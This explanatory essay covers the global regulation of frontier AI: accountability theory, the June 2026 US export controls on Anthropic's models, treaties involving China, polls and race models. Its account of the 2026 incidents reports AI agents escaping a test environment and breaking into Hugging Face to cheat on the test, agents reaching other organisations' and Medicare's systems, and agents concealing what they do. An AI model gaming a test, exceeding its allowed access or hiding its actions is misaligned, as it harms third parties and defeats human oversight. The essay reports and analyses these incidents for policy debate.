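# State leadership, democratic accountability and the global regulation of frontier AI

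## Frontier AI, the kinds of rules, and the argument in outline

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build them. Since 2023, governments have argued about what limits to place on those companies and whether one government can set such limits alone. Many commentators hold, and national leaders partly share, the view that the limits have to come from enforceable agreements between states, and that such agreements are hard to reach while the governments that host the leading companies hold back. A reader can accept some steps of this argument and reject others.

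### The models and their makers

These models are called "general-purpose" because the same model can write software, draft a contract and look for security flaws, unlike AI built for one job, such as reading breast scans. Developers (here, the companies that train frontier models) also run them as agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Because the definition of a frontier model applies "at a given time", the products it covers keep changing. A frontier model is ordinary within a year or two. Legislators who want to cover these products have to set a threshold, of capability or of computing power, and keep revising it.

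The few companies that make frontier AI are concentrated in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (DeepSeek and some others). American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* also reports the panel's figures that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Next Web (2026) presented the combined 90% as the two countries' share of the computing power that trains the most capable systems. That claim goes beyond the figures, which cover these supercomputers whatever their owners run on them.

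A host state is one whose law applies directly to a frontier developer because the company is based there, which in practice means the United States or China. In June 2026, for example, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Users abroad lost access because of an order from a government they had no vote in.

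Canada, Norway and Singapore are middle powers, with diplomatic weight but no developer at the frontier. Many governments have fewer advantages than these three. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the newest models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

### Five kinds of instrument

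A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, functions as a statute across the member states. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and the next president can withdraw it. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary federal process. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that ratify it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which has been open for signature since September 2024.

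The other two instruments, political declarations and company pledges, state intentions but create no legal duty. Recent declarations by leaders include *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September with 22 signatures, and the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November. Several developers made pledges that President Biden publicly recognised in 2023. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies have signed the Trump administration's White House accord, and on 3 December they and the administration set dates for it.

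The form of an instrument can be a poor guide to its force. The process in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, while the June directive to Anthropic took two products off the market. Biometric Update reported that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and found preventive rules forming in all three, with different scope, legal force and enforcement.

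A voluntary commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. A binding commitment creates a legal duty, even if no one can make the promisor keep it. An enforceable commitment is a binding one whose breach others can detect and penalize. A treaty with no inspectors or penalties is binding but may be unenforceable.

### Why the subject reached heads of government in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

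The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline. It then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills when its agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, writes in the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's review traced this to reward hacking, the pursuit of a good score by means the designers did not intend. Investigators found that about 700 agents took part. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN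 Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

OpenAI conceded in a technical report on 26 August that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach (Axios, 2026). The company also called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026).

The UN panel then made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel was more careful than some of the coverage, giving neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation and declining to predict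 a severe loss of control. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

Other incidents followed. Anthropic reported that AI systems under evaluation had reached third parties' computer systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

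All of these cases happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered any of them. The most famous case, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, is weaker evidence of cross-border risk than its fame suggests, because both companies are American. The Medicare case did much less damage, but it is the one in which an American developer's agent entered another government's systems.

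Warnings from inside the industry had started earlier. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with the end of 2026 as the deadline, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments are far from reaching one. The General Assembly's next step is an informal meeting on 15 December 2026, meant to build political support for a dialogue in May 2027.

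In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged frontier developers to slow down because safeguards were falling behind. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that concerns from AI companies' own representatives had prompted the initiative he launched with Finland's president, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus mentions that powerful systems might escape human control. A prospectus is a poor guide to what executives believe, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Amodei's call for his own industry to slow down is harder to dismiss, although some politicians suspect that leading companies want rules that would entrench their position.

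### The argument, step by step

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The risks of frontier AI cross borders, so national law is not enough.
2. Voluntary commitments give way under competition, so commitments must be enforceable.
3. Only states can make and enforce such commitments, and host states must lead.
4. Divergent strategies and industry lobbying keep host states from leading.
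5. Rules of this weight must answer to the public.

The claims about borders, pledges and states support the demand for enforceable agreements. Divergence and lobbying explain why states have not reached such agreements, and any agreement they do reach must provide for accountability to the public.

Awasthi makes nearly the whole argument. She points out that a developer may train a system in one country and run it on servers in another, and that the effects may appear in a third. Investigating across borders is also hard. When Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, Beijing rejected the attribution. On pledges, she argues that a company that spends heavily on safety testing risks falling behind one that does not. She finds the same fear of falling behind among governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping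 agreed in Washington on an incident hotline but not on any common rules.

Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, accepts most of this in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, but he wants the United Nations to lead. His reason is that most countries of the Global South use frontier models without producing any, and they may carry a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Rules written by Washington and Beijing alone could be accountable to American voters and still leave out the public in those countries.

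Evidence could overturn only some of the argument's premises. The effects of AI across borders, the behaviour of companies under competition and the reasons why host states hold back are empirical matters. The premise that rules should be accountable to the public is normative, so evidence cannot settle it. The premise that host states must lead could be either kind of claim. It may mean that agreements fail when host states do not lead, which can be tested against the record of past treaties. Or it may mean that a state with frontier AI companies on its soil has a duty to go first, which is a moral claim that the treaty record cannot establish.

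The step from "pledges fail" to "commitments must be enforceable" also involves a value judgement. Someone who thinks the risks are small, or the gains from speed very large, can accept that pledges fail and see no need to replace them. The argument therefore also has to assume that the risks justify coercion before the evidence is complete. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* says that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but may miss the chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence. Ohemeng-Boamah concedes that apocalyptic claims remain unproven but thinks governments should act anyway.

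Some of the premises are also in tension with one another. If two countries host nearly all the developers, two national laws would reach nearly all frontier development, and the case for a treaty then depends less on where developers are than on each government's fear that the other will not legislate. Released model weights complicate this, because anyone can copy them and run them anywhere. The claim that host states must lead also sits uneasily with the claim that something keeps them from leading. If the obstacles are permanent, the recommendation cannot be carried out. Its supporters have to believe that divergence and lobbying can change, or that somebody else can persuade the host states to lead.

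Some critics want faster enforcement. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, says politicians have misidentified the problem, which is primarily that society is losing control of the companies, and only secondarily the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, but he argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the US government could act now by applying existing European law and the laws against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Spielkamp agrees that rules need strong penalties, but he thinks national and European law can already provide them. His proposal is quicker than a treaty, but it largely leaves out Chinese developers and depends on the US government's willingness to prosecute American companies.

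At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US vice-president J. D. Vance warned that regulation could choke AI's development and said that a new industrial revolution would not come if governments stopped innovators from taking risks. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

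Vance spoke seventeen months before the Hugging Face breach. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, but its purpose is to protect AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains. The American position on common limits for developers has changed less. Awasthi reports that at the Washington summit Trump rejected any "globalist" scheme for governing AI.

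## Who should answer to whom: democratic accountability

Almost everyone who writes about frontier AI wants somebody to be accountable for it, but they mean different things by the word. People use it for openness, good conduct, obedience to voters and punishment. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the concept had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it narrowly enough to determine whether a particular official or company is accountable.

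### What accountability consists of

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, exposes bad administration but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing over information.

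This makes accountability narrower than transparency. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, under which the biggest frontier developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell state officials about critical safety incidents. Publishing a framework provides transparency, but nobody in particular has to read it. Incident reports go to identifiable officials, which is at least the start of an accountability relationship.

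Accountability also differs from responsibility, in the sense of good character, and from legitimacy, which concerns the right to rule. A developer that holds back a risky model without being asked has acted responsibly without answering to anyone. A colonial governor answered to a ministry at home, sometimes strictly, but this gave him no right to govern the colony.

Bovens also distinguishes consultation, in which people give their opinions before a decision, from accountability for a decision already made. The timing matters a good deal when the decision concerns a risk of irreversible harm.

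### Accountable to whom?

Bovens's definition does not specify who the forum should be. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two answers. On the participation model, the powerful should answer to the people their decisions affect. On the delegation model, they should answer to the people who entrusted them with power.

Under both the delegation and participation models, an elected national government answers to roughly the same people, since voters both choose the government and live under it. Across borders, the two groups differ. Grant and Keohane's example is the World Bank, which governments created and finance. Under the delegation model, the Bank should answer to the US Treasury, among others, and under the participation model, to the poor people whose lives its loans change. The June 2026 case is similar. Howard Lutnick, the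 US commerce secretary who ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, answers to the president who appointed him, and the president answers to American voters. A company abroad that lost access to Fable 5 had delegated no authority to anyone. There is therefore no accountability gap under the delegation model, but under the participation model the gap covers nearly everyone outside the United States.

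Neither model works well on its own. Making power-holders answer to everyone they affect is too broad a test. Grant and Keohane point out that it would entitle everyone who buys petrol to a say in OPEC's decisions. The problem is worse for frontier AI, which might affect almost everyone, because the world's population cannot question a company as a single body. Grant and Keohane also doubt that a global public exists. In a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. Delegation is too narrow a test, because states and multinational firms acquired much of their power without any delegation from the world's population. Looking only for broken mandates would therefore miss them.

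Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The AI examples here are additions to theirs:

- Hierarchical: a superior can discipline or remove a subordinate. Lutnick's position under the president is of this kind.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another, typically states overseeing an international body. An AI inspectorate with a board of member governments would work this way.
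- Fiscal: a funder can demand reports and cut the money. A government unhappy with the United Nations' work on AI could withhold its dues.
- Legal: courts check conduct against formal rules. A customer of Anthropic sued the US government over the June order.
- Market: investors and customers can take their money elsewhere, for instance after a developer's agents break into somebody's systems.
- Peer: organisations judge their counterparts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports, according to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*.
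- Public reputational: a bad name is itself the cost. After critics attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to lawmakers, the company promised to rewrite parts of it, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report.

The number of accountability mechanisms is a poor guide to safety, because each one empowers somebody with particular interests. Anthropic's own customers complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, so accountability to the market may push a developer to weaken them. The companies that the new standards authority is meant to check will also fund it, which gives them financial leverage over it. Its founders modelled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, but FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Austin sees no equivalent behind the AI authority.

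### The export controls of June 2026

When its models were suspended, Anthropic had to answer to the Commerce Department. The department should have answered to someone too, because it had used an unusual power.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns about "jailbreaking", or getting round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg News saw.

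Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in making the problem look small, but the government published nothing that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

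If Anthropic is the actor and Commerce the forum, the obligation clearly existed, backed by prison and fines. But the consequence came before the company had a proper chance to explain itself. Bovens classes a direct order as control, which counts as accountability only when it works through explanation and judgement. The next two weeks came closer to his definition. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick as saying that the government had spent them working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether.

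By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. So a forum questioned the company, judged it and then relented, but outsiders could not see a standard. Grant and Keohane require one, because they hold that the relation is closer to coercion unless both the rules and the authority of the people applying them are generally recognized. Another developer could learn from the events of June that the government might shut off its product, but could learn little about what would prevent that.

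The Commerce Department's own accountability was weaker. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, the department had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. It had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Such letters are routine for sales of chips to particular buyers in China, but it was new for one to cover every foreign national anywhere.

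The legal theory was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it authority over remote access. The customer who sued, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, argued among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. A court is a proper forum in Bovens's sense, but it is doubtful that it could do much here, since the controls ended within three weeks.

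Foreign governments had no forum for holding US officials to account. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European officials could complain and bargain, but they could not require Lutnick to justify himself.

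Meyer and Sitaraman had described this style of government the year before in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). They argue that presidents of both parties increasingly regulate the economy directly, using broad powers over national security, foreign affairs and emergencies. Courts defer more to a president than to an agency, and the president is not bound by the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to give notice of new rules and take comments. The resulting regulation is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

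Their answer to the objection that voters elect the president appears in a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Legislation reflects compromise among representatives from across the country, and agency procedure gives affected parties a chance to take part, whereas a president regulating alone chooses whom to consult. An election every four years is an imprecise way to decide a question such as whether one narrow jailbreak justified an 18-day shutdown.

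Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this critique to the June suspension, but it fits only loosely. Meyer and Sitaraman define presidential regulation by the president's use of his own powers, and in June a department acted under an export statute that Congress had passed. Their criticisms about the lack of procedure and the ease of reversal still apply. Policy is also unstable across administrations. President Biden required companies to share safety test results with the government, which Meyer and Sitaraman cite as an example of presidential regulation, and President Trump scrapped the requirement, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A year later, his administration was negotiating case by case over much the same kind of vulnerability.

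The department's position has some merit. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, given what these models can reportedly do, and notes that Commerce used the tools it had. Commerce also could not sensibly publish instructions for a jailbreak, but that justifies withholding only the technique, not the legal basis or the test that a model had to pass. A judge or a congressional committee could have examined whatever had to stay secret in a closed session.

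Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who generally oppose heavy rules for AI, also objected to the "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. The libertarian Cato Institute called the shortage of known facts troubling for the rule of law and asked Congress to legislate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process with clear and technically grounded criteria. These critics want different amounts of regulation, but they agree that whoever holds the power should have to give reasons.

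### A chief executive who sets the risk

In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained how his company's view of strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. He said OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice."

The argument that nobody elected Altman is incomplete, because nobody elects the heads of car companies either, and their products also kill people. Carmakers, however, must meet safety standards set by a public authority, and they answer to regulators and courts when they break them. Election is one way to make somebody answer for a risk, but it would be a strange one for company executives. The better complaint against Altman's position is that the public has set no comparable limit on the risk he may choose.

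Some of the parts of accountability that Bovens describes are missing, and even the actor is hard to identify. Altman speaks for the company, but engineers, safety staff and directors all take part in a decision to release a model, and each can blame the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat every member as guilty, or hold each person responsible for their own contribution. Spielkamp's proposal of fines or prison terms mixes these strategies, because fining the corporation does not require identifying a culprit, while a fair prison sentence requires proof of what the individual did.

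Altman explained himself in an interview, where he could choose how much to say. Bovens accepts that a duty to explain can be informal, as long as the actor isn't free to give whatever account he likes. Shareholders are a poor forum for accountability. They can take back the power they delegated to management, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the firm profits at outsiders' expense.

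The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, looks more promising, since it has opened an investigation of several AI companies over possible harm to consumers and has the legal authority to demand answers. Yet an FTC official explained the agency's stance by saying the country needs to win the "SI race" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), and Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Austin infers that the agency may use enforcement to discourage caution. One official's remark is thin evidence for that, but it does show that having a forum is not enough, because the forum may judge a company by its speed.

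If a developer's system enables fraud or the theft of a database, a court can hear the case afterwards and order compensation. Some developers also warn of human extinction, which would leave no court to hear the case. The prospect of punishment can restrain people in advance, as both Bovens and Grant and Keohane recognise, but only if they expect somebody to be around to punish them. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances, under which an actor needs another institution's agreement before acting. In the US Constitution, impeachment belongs to accountability and the veto to checks and balances. For the worst risks, the public needs something closer to a veto, such as a licence that a developer must obtain before training or release.

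### Can an international body be democratic?

An international agency with the power to refuse such a licence would face the objection that international organisations cannot be democratic. Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, made this argument in 1999. He reasoned that the larger the political unit, the more its citizens have to delegate, until they no longer control the people who decide.

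The chain of accountability is long even within a country. Voters choose representatives, representatives empower ministers, and ministers direct civil servants, each answering to the one before. An AI inspectorate would add more links. A government instructs its diplomats, the diplomats sit on a governing board, the board appoints a director, and the director sends the inspectors. A Canadian who objects to an inspection rule could try to vote out her government over it, but she would have to put it ahead of issues such as taxes and hospitals. If she succeeded, the new government would have one seat on the board. Dahl also doubted that citizens have much control over foreign policy even in established democracies, which makes the first international link especially weak. In Grant and Keohane's reading, his argument leaves a stark choice between giving up some benefits of cooperation and accepting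 rule by undemocratic bodies.

Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studies the European Union, thinks that critics compare international bodies with an ideal democracy that doesn't exist. In a passage that Grant and Keohane quote, he argues that the EU's procedures, including those that insulate certain decisions from politics, match "the general practice of most modern democracies" for similar functions. National democracies also let central bankers set interest rates and judges settle constitutional disputes. On this view, Dahl makes the wrong comparison, because the realistic alternative to an international AI agency is less a well-informed parliament than a letter like Lutnick's or a chief executive's judgement.

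Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations are generally more accountable than private firms, because member states supervise them, fund them and can remove their leaders. Powerful states face mostly peer pressure and reputational damage from outside. But multilateral organisations answer mainly to the strongest governments. Dahl can therefore be right that these bodies are undemocratic even if his followers are wrong to call them unaccountable.

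In 2006 Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a standard of legitimacy that does not require global democracy. Roughly, an institution has the right to rule if democratic states continue to consent to it and if it respects basic human rights, does better than the feasible alternatives, and keeps to its own rules and purposes. It must also give outsiders enough information to contest whether it meets these conditions. The comparison with alternatives is difficult for a frontier AI agency, because its main achievement might be preventing a catastrophe, and nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen.

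The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who have applied the legitimacy debate to AI, object to this focus on results. They argue that writers on AI governance mostly ask whether arrangements produce good outcomes and neglect who gets to decide. In their view, legitimate global governance must meet at least a democratic minimum, and much of the governance that exists does not. They share some of Dahl's demand for democracy but not his conclusion that it cannot be met.

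How much the long chain of accountability matters probably depends on the agency's job. Moravcsik's comparison is convincing for a body that counts chips, inspects data centres or checks whether a developer ran the tests it reported, because democracies routinely give such work to specialists. The comparison is much less convincing for a body that decides how much danger is acceptable or which countries get access to a powerful model. Those are choices between values, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody a special right to make them. A treaty could keep those choices with governments and legislatures and leave the agency to check compliance. That would shorten the chain for those choices but make revisions slower.

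### An agreement with China in it

All these replies assume that at least some of the governments in charge answer to voters. China's does not, and an agreement without China would leave out one of the two host states.

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that negotiates on their behalf, so no design of the agency will make it democratically accountable to them. Anyone who insists on that accountability must either give up the agreement or settle for one among democracies, which would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

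A government that does not answer to its own people can still answer to other governments for a particular promise. A treaty could require each party to declare its largest training runs, allow other parties to question the declaration, and penalize proven breaches. This would contain Bovens's elements of accountability, with a state as the actor and its treaty partners as the forum. Grant and Keohane name the World Trade Organization, to which both the United States and China belong, as a rare case in which powerful states accepted legal supervision of this sort. Trade rules are easier to enforce, however, because an injured country can retaliate with tariffs, while a state that discovers a secret training run may have no comparable response.

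Buchanan and Keohane's standard offers a partial solution because it relies on the consent of democratic states. China's signature would then make the agreement effective, but legitimacy would come from the continuing consent of the democracies, whose citizens can withdraw it. A Chinese citizen might fairly ask why the legitimacy of an agreement that binds her depends on voters in other countries. Under the participation model, she has a claim that the agreement cannot satisfy.

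Democratic states also fall short on accountability, because even a perfectly accountable American government would answer only to Americans. Grant and Keohane warn that domestic democracy can work against people outside the border, and the June order did so. They also worry that officials of different governments who cooperate can end up colluding against outsiders. If Washington and Beijing struck a bargain alone, the two host states might well agree on rules that preserve their lead. Giving seats to governments that host no developer would help, provided those governments could demand information and delay decisions, since observers would have transparency at best.

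Including China therefore involves a real democratic compromise. That compromise is easier to defend in a narrow agreement on testing or incident reporting than in one that lets the parties supervise what people say to a model or ask of it, because a treaty should not help a government censor its citizens.

### What the polls can tell

Americans appear to want more regulation than they have. Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. She also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the autumn in which 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter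 federal regulation.

In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Pew finished its interviews before the Hugging Face breach, so the rise in concern was not a reaction to it.

Both writers want stronger rules and picked figures that help their case, and neither gives sample sizes or the full questions. The wording matters most for the question about a pause. As Austin describes it, the Journal's item combines AI development with data centre construction, so somebody worried about the local electricity supply could say yes without any view about frontier models. The Quinnipiac item is better because it mentions a drawback, though "slows down" is a mild one. It would be useful to know how many of the 86% would still agree if the drawback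 were higher bills, a lost job or a Chinese lead.

None of these questions concerns an international agreement. A voter can want strict federal rules but oppose foreign inspections of American data centres, or support a treaty only if China signs first. Combining answers about domestic regulation cannot separate these views, but survey experiments can do so by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a proposal, for example with and without inspections or Chinese participation.

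Large majorities in polls also do not make anybody accountable. Polls can make a government responsive, but Bovens distinguishes responsiveness from accountability. Poll respondents cannot summon Lutnick or Altman, ask them a follow-up question or impose a penalty. The respondents in all four polls were Americans, so the polls excluded the foreign users whom the June order cut off and the Australians affected by the Medicare incident, who are also outside the American electorate.

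## Whether national law is enough

Legislators mostly weigh the harm to people who can vote for them. Suppose a precaution would cost American developers $3 billion a year and prevent $8 billion of damage, $2 billion of it in the United States. The world would be better off with the precaution, but a Congress that counted only American losses would reject it. Economists call the other $6 billion an externality, a cost to people who have no part in the decision.

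Some harm from AI has already crossed borders. Agents that escaped their developers' control in 2026 attacked European and Australian websites as well as American ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. None of the known attacks did damage on the scale of the example above, so they are stronger evidence that AI can cause harm across borders than that the harm will be large.

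National law may also fall short because of a race to the bottom, in which each government keeps its rules looser than it would like for fear of losing an industry or a strategic lead to a rival. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned in Dublin in October that fierce competition might lead companies to neglect safety and spend too little on testing, according to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*. Whether governments are in a similar position depends on what each would gain or lose by adopting strict rules alone.

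### A game with two host states

Two states, A and B, each host developers and must either restrain them or let them race. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But if B restrains its developers, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is A's better choice whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3, an outcome known as the prisoner's dilemma. A state that passed a strict law on its own would get 1.

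Suppose that an agreement attaches a penalty p to racing, and that the other side detects racing with probability q. A racer then expects to lose qp. Against a restrained rival, racing is worth 4 − qp and restraint is worth 3, so restraint is at least as good once qp reaches 1. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 2 − qp and restraint is worth 1, which gives the same threshold. The penalty must therefore be at least 1.25 if inspectors catch four breaches in five, and at least 4, the full payoff from racing alone, if they catch one in four. An agreement with weak verification needs very harsh penalties, which states may be unwilling to impose.

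States that face each other repeatedly might restrain their developers without an outside penalty. Suppose each does so until the other races, then races in every later round. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A state that races first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be 0.5 or more.

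This assumes that each side notices a breach after a single round. If noticing takes two rounds, a state that cheats collects the payoff of 4 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.71. The weight on the future also falls if the game might end soon. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate permanently sees no later round in which the loser could retaliate, so the threat doesn't deter it. Patience also makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, because if each state expects the other to race forever, neither gains by stopping first.

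### From a dilemma to a problem of trust

If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A prefers restraint when B restrains, by 3 to 2.5, but still prefers to race when B races, by 2 to 1. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. This is an assurance game, in which neither state is tempted to race if the other restrains, but each has to be confident that the other will restrain.

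If A thinks B will restrain with probability x, restraint is worth 1 + 2x to A and racing is worth 2 + 0.5x, so A restrains only if x is at least two-thirds. Washington and Beijing would need a lot of trust in each other to meet that threshold. Even a weak penalty helps, though, since an expected loss of 0.5 from racing lowers the threshold to one-third.

Which of the two games describes AI depends largely on the prize for winning and how bad a shared disaster would be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the best-known model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that disaster was no worse than the worst kind of defeat. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each competitor has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a competitor down, so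 its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0.

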